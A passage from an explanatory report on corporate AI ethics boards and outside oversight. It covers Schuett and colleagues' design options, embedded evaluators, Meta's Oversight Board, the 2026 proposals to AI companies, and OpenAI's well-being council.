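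Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington and one of the nine who resigned, concludes from Axon that a company can set ethics aside when there is money to be made, because ethics is open to interpretation and nobody can enforce it. "Law needs to be a backstop", he told The Markup, because law is how a society decides what to forbid and what to require. In 2019 the ethics board had likewise called for governments to regulate face recognition. It had also said that advisers might be useful in the meantime, because legislatures and courts are slow to respond to new technology.

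The Edmonton trial shows that a law also needs someone able to enforce it in time. Alberta requires a privacy assessment for projects like this one, and the police submitted theirs on the day they announced the trial. Biometric Update reported in *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* that the province's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed her approval first. The police replied that they only had to submit the assessment, and went ahead with the trial.

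A fault then stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to extend the trial into January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In April 2026 the city's police commission was still waiting for the police's report, which it expected to receive before any further step. The police do not appear to have published any results since.

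## Design choices proposed for AI developers

Axon's advisers worked out many of their rules as they went along, and Google never published most of the terms for its council. Schuett and colleagues tried to list what a company building advanced AI should decide beforehand, under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Their main concern is accidents and misuse that could harm many people, so they ask how much each option would reduce that risk. They recommend no single design because they think the right choices depend too much on the company.

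### Responsibilities

An ethics board could take on one or more of six jobs:

- advising the board of directors, for instance on research priorities, military partnerships or new investors
- overseeing the release of models and the publication of research
- supporting risk assessments, for instance by pointing out missing hazards or trying to get round a safety filter
- reviewing how the company manages risk in general
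- interpreting the company's ethics principles
- acting as a contact for whistleblowers

Release decisions offer one of the best chances to prevent harm, because the company can still fix the model or hold it back. But they require technical knowledge and time that part-time board members may lack. Helping with risk assessments can also backfire. The company's own testers may test less carefully if they expect the ethics board to catch what they miss, even though its members have made only a quick check.

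Having a board interpret a company's principles works best when the principles are public and staff take them seriously. The board might decide, for example, that releasing an easily misused model would break a promise to be socially beneficial. But a company can rewrite its principles, as Google did in 2025.

An ethics board could act as a contact for whistleblowers. If a manager threatens to fire an engineer for mentioning a serious flaw, the engineer could tell the board without giving dangerous details to the press. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but warn that doing it badly could make things worse. A case at OpenAI suggests why staff might want such a contact. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they appealed to three of the company's oversight groups, including its Mission Advisory Council, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its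 own*. They denied being the source of a press leak and wrote that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

### Legal structure

An internal ethics board usually learns more than an external one because its members work for the company and know whom to ask and how decisions really get made. But senior managers can disband it whenever they like.

An external ethics board has less access to the developer's internal information than an internal board does, but it can be a separate nonprofit or company that can sign a contract with the developer and sue if the developer breaks it.

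Even then, the directors stay in charge, and a company that ignores a decision only breaches a contract. Schuett and colleagues add that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over.

Which structure reduces risk more depends on how the company is likely to go wrong. Insiders are more likely to find a hazard that nobody has noticed. An external ethics board with a contract has some legal means to resist if executives want to release the model despite a hazard that staff have noticed.

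### Membership

The first appointments matter most, and Schuett and colleagues cite the objections to two of the people Google appointed in 2019. They suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should usually choose the first members, as happened at Meta's Oversight Board. The ethics board should then choose its own new members, because the company could otherwise gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and members should never be removed for how they decided a case.

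Most of the ethics boards studied had between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can take on more cases and include people from more backgrounds, which makes it more likely that someone will spot an unfamiliar risk. A smaller board agrees more easily, but one member's conflict of interest matters more. Executives are more likely to listen to senior members, which is especially useful when the board can only advise.

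None of the existing external ethics boards seemed to require full-time work. Full-time members could study a complicated release properly, but few qualified people are available full-time, and paying several of them would be expensive.

### Decision-making

Voting and meeting rules can prevent an ethics board from acting. The board may be unable to object in time if it needs too many members present or too large a majority, or if only the company can call an urgent meeting.

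Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days. Outside testers report that it gives beginners useful help with making a pathogen. The company's engineers believe new filters have solved the problem, but the ethics board votes 7–4 against the release.

An advisory ethics board sends its objection to the chief executive and perhaps the directors. They may well agree to wait if the engineers only need another week to test the filters. If they disagree, they can release the model on schedule without breaking any promise. The seven members can then resign, or publish their reasons if the operating principles allow it, and employees may take their side. Much of this pressure would come only after the model's release.

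Under a binding design, the contract might forbid a release without the ethics board's approval. The company would have to improve the model or persuade two members to change their votes. The contract could also contain an override. For example, Schuett and colleagues mention letting the directors overrule the ethics board by the same majority, which here would be six votes out of nine.

If the company released the model anyway, the ethics board could sue. The board would have lost little money, so damages might be small unless the contract had fixed a payment in advance. Members who heard of the plan early enough could ask a court to order the company to wait, but the court might not act within ten days. A late victory would still be useful if the model ran only on the company's own computers, because the company could withdraw it, but nobody could recover copies that people had already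 downloaded.

Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions would probably reduce risk more than advisory ones, but they expect many companies to refuse to give up so much control. A contract that made the board's decisions binding might have most of its effect before any dispute, because executives who need approval have a reason to show members the evidence early.

### Resources

An ethics board's funding can come from the company, directly or through a trust, or from philanthropists. A company that pays the board directly can use the next payment as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer less direct funding.

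Managers can leave things out of the information they give the board, send it late or bury it in long documents. Board members can get to know employees and ask them directly, but this takes time, and a whistleblower's account may be too negative. The paper recommends cross-checking sources and says internal auditors and outside assurance firms are likely to be the most objective.

### Ethics boards and outside auditors

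Schuett and colleagues write that ethics boards "do not serve a function that no other organizational structure serves". An ethics board mostly supports or repeats the work of directors, internal auditors and safety teams. Schuett and colleagues justify this repetition as an extra layer of defence, which seems worthwhile when a mistake could be catastrophic.

An extra layer of oversight helps most when it fails for different reasons from the others. An ethics board that relies on the same management briefing as the directors will probably miss the same problems.

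Outside auditors may soon add another layer of oversight. The White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had already said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

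In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, proposes that no developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Evaluators should have full editorial control over their findings. Each developer should embed evaluators from several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. The evaluators would examine the developer's models, serious incidents and safety practices.

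Evaluators working on these terms could support risk assessments and review risk management, two of the six jobs, better than most part-time ethics boards. Schuett and colleagues themselves asked why a company willing to be audited would commission the audit through an ethics board. But test results cannot determine how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. An ethics board could help with those judgements, particularly if it received the auditors' findings directly rather than through management.

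Auditors chosen and paid by a company also face doubts about their independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities linked with effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the nonprofit Guidelight and once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. A past job does not prove that anyone has softened a finding, but if companies recruit auditors and ethics board members from the same small circle, both groups may miss the same problems.

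Bak-Coleman also compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a government regulator, which makes their position much stronger.

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared the Forum's letter with three others published between July and October 2026, including one signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers. All four letters called for independent oversight, but they had different priorities and few signatories in common.

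### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the main working example of a binding ethics board. Meta funds a trust, which funds a limited liability company, and that company contracts with the members. Meta appoints the trustees, who manage the company and formally appoint the members. Schuett and colleagues gave the annual budget as $20 million and noted that Meta had funded the trust several years ahead. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

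Meta's Oversight Board has narrow binding power. The board, which had 20 members at the time, describes its decisions on individual pieces of content as binding (Oversight Board, 2026). It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta has to answer but can reject.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations "either whole or in part". Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own tally in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Turner credits the Oversight Board with more specific notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government report.

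This is a much longer record than Google's council or Axon's ethics board left. The 75 percent figure is harder to interpret, because it counts small concessions and full policy changes equally. The decisions can take months and cover a tiny fraction of the millions of requests the Oversight Board receives, according to the Engadget story *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

Meta can still make its largest policy choices alone, because the contract binds it only on individual posts and not on the rules that apply to all of them. In January 2025 it changed its rules on fact-checking and moderation without the Oversight Board's input. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 human rights advocates, fact-checkers and others then urged the board's members to resign together.

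### The proposals of 2026

Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional law professor, and Ronaldo Lemos, a technology lawyer, want frontier developers to consider independent bodies that rule on specific questions and publish their reasons. Both are members of the Oversight Board. They were responding to a blog post in which Amodei called for the industry to explore stronger ways of governing itself.

The proposed minimum terms would bar the company from taking back the board's funding. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. They would come from around the world and control who joined the board. The board's remit would be clear but adaptable, and would include a duty to act. The company would have to respond publicly to both the board's binding decisions and its recommendations.

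Yoshino and Lemos also want standards that a company cannot change when they become inconvenient, such as a charter it commits to in advance or international human rights law. On these grounds, they criticize Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which they call "genuinely innovative", because its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve for only one year. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* adds that the principles Anthropic wrote for its model Claude give users no rights and include no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims.

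On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board asked that any oversight body have diverse members, not work in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees, according to a Chinese news flash, Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026). The Board's own independence is open to question, since Meta funds it and appoints its trustees.

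The Oversight Board could benefit from this argument, because new clients could bring it money and credibility. In *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, Bell (2026) describes the board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. According to AInauten's summary of the Engadget story, some AI companies had privately said they were open to working with the board, but Meta had so far declined to allow it. Yoshino and Lemos disclose that they are members and admit that the board is "far from perfect".

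The claim that the structure of Meta's Oversight Board would suit AI companies is partly convincing, since secure funding, fixed terms and published reasons for decisions would help almost any ethics board. It is less clear whether a process designed to review social media posts could handle the release of an AI model.

Meta's compliance with its Oversight Board's rulings on 200 posts is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a ruling against its most important product. Oversight Board members can look at a post, compare it with existing rules and tell Meta to restore or delete it, and losing one case does Meta very little harm. A decision about releasing a model may affect a large part of a developer's revenue, and the evidence is technical, confidential and partly about what other people might do with the model later.

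Speed is another difficulty. The Oversight Board can speed up its process, but its bylaws normally require eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and two days' notice for remote ones. A board that rules on model releases would need test results before launch, technical staff to interpret them and a deadline measured in days. The contract would also have to specify whether the developer releases the model if the members reach no decision.

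The content model is much better suited to disputes about how a released model treats people. For instance, users could complain that a chatbot had wrongly refused to discuss a political subject, and the members could compare its answers with the developer's published principles. The developer could then correct the model, and each ruling would help settle later cases. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly treats the Oversight Board as one layer among several, alongside academic laboratories, watchdogs and councils of users.

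### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of specialists in mental health, child development and technology who would advise the company on healthy uses of ChatGPT and its video app, Sora. The council's role is purely advisory, and OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

OpenAI consulted some of the members before it formally set up the council. They helped it choose which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their comments also made the messages more caring and respectful.

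The council had much less effect on a product OpenAI expected to help it grow. Hours after the company introduced the council in October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. In January 2026 the members unanimously objected to this "adult mode", according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access to it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming close bonds with the chatbot.

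OpenAI had already told them that it planned to go ahead. The worry about minors was well founded, since the company's age detection had at times mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week.

In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company confirmed this to the Financial Times, and cites concerns among employees and investors and difficulties in training the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also gives the advisers some of the credit. They may have strengthened the opposition inside the company, but OpenAI kept the plan for about two months after their unanimous objection and dropped it only when the employees and investors it depended on had also objected.
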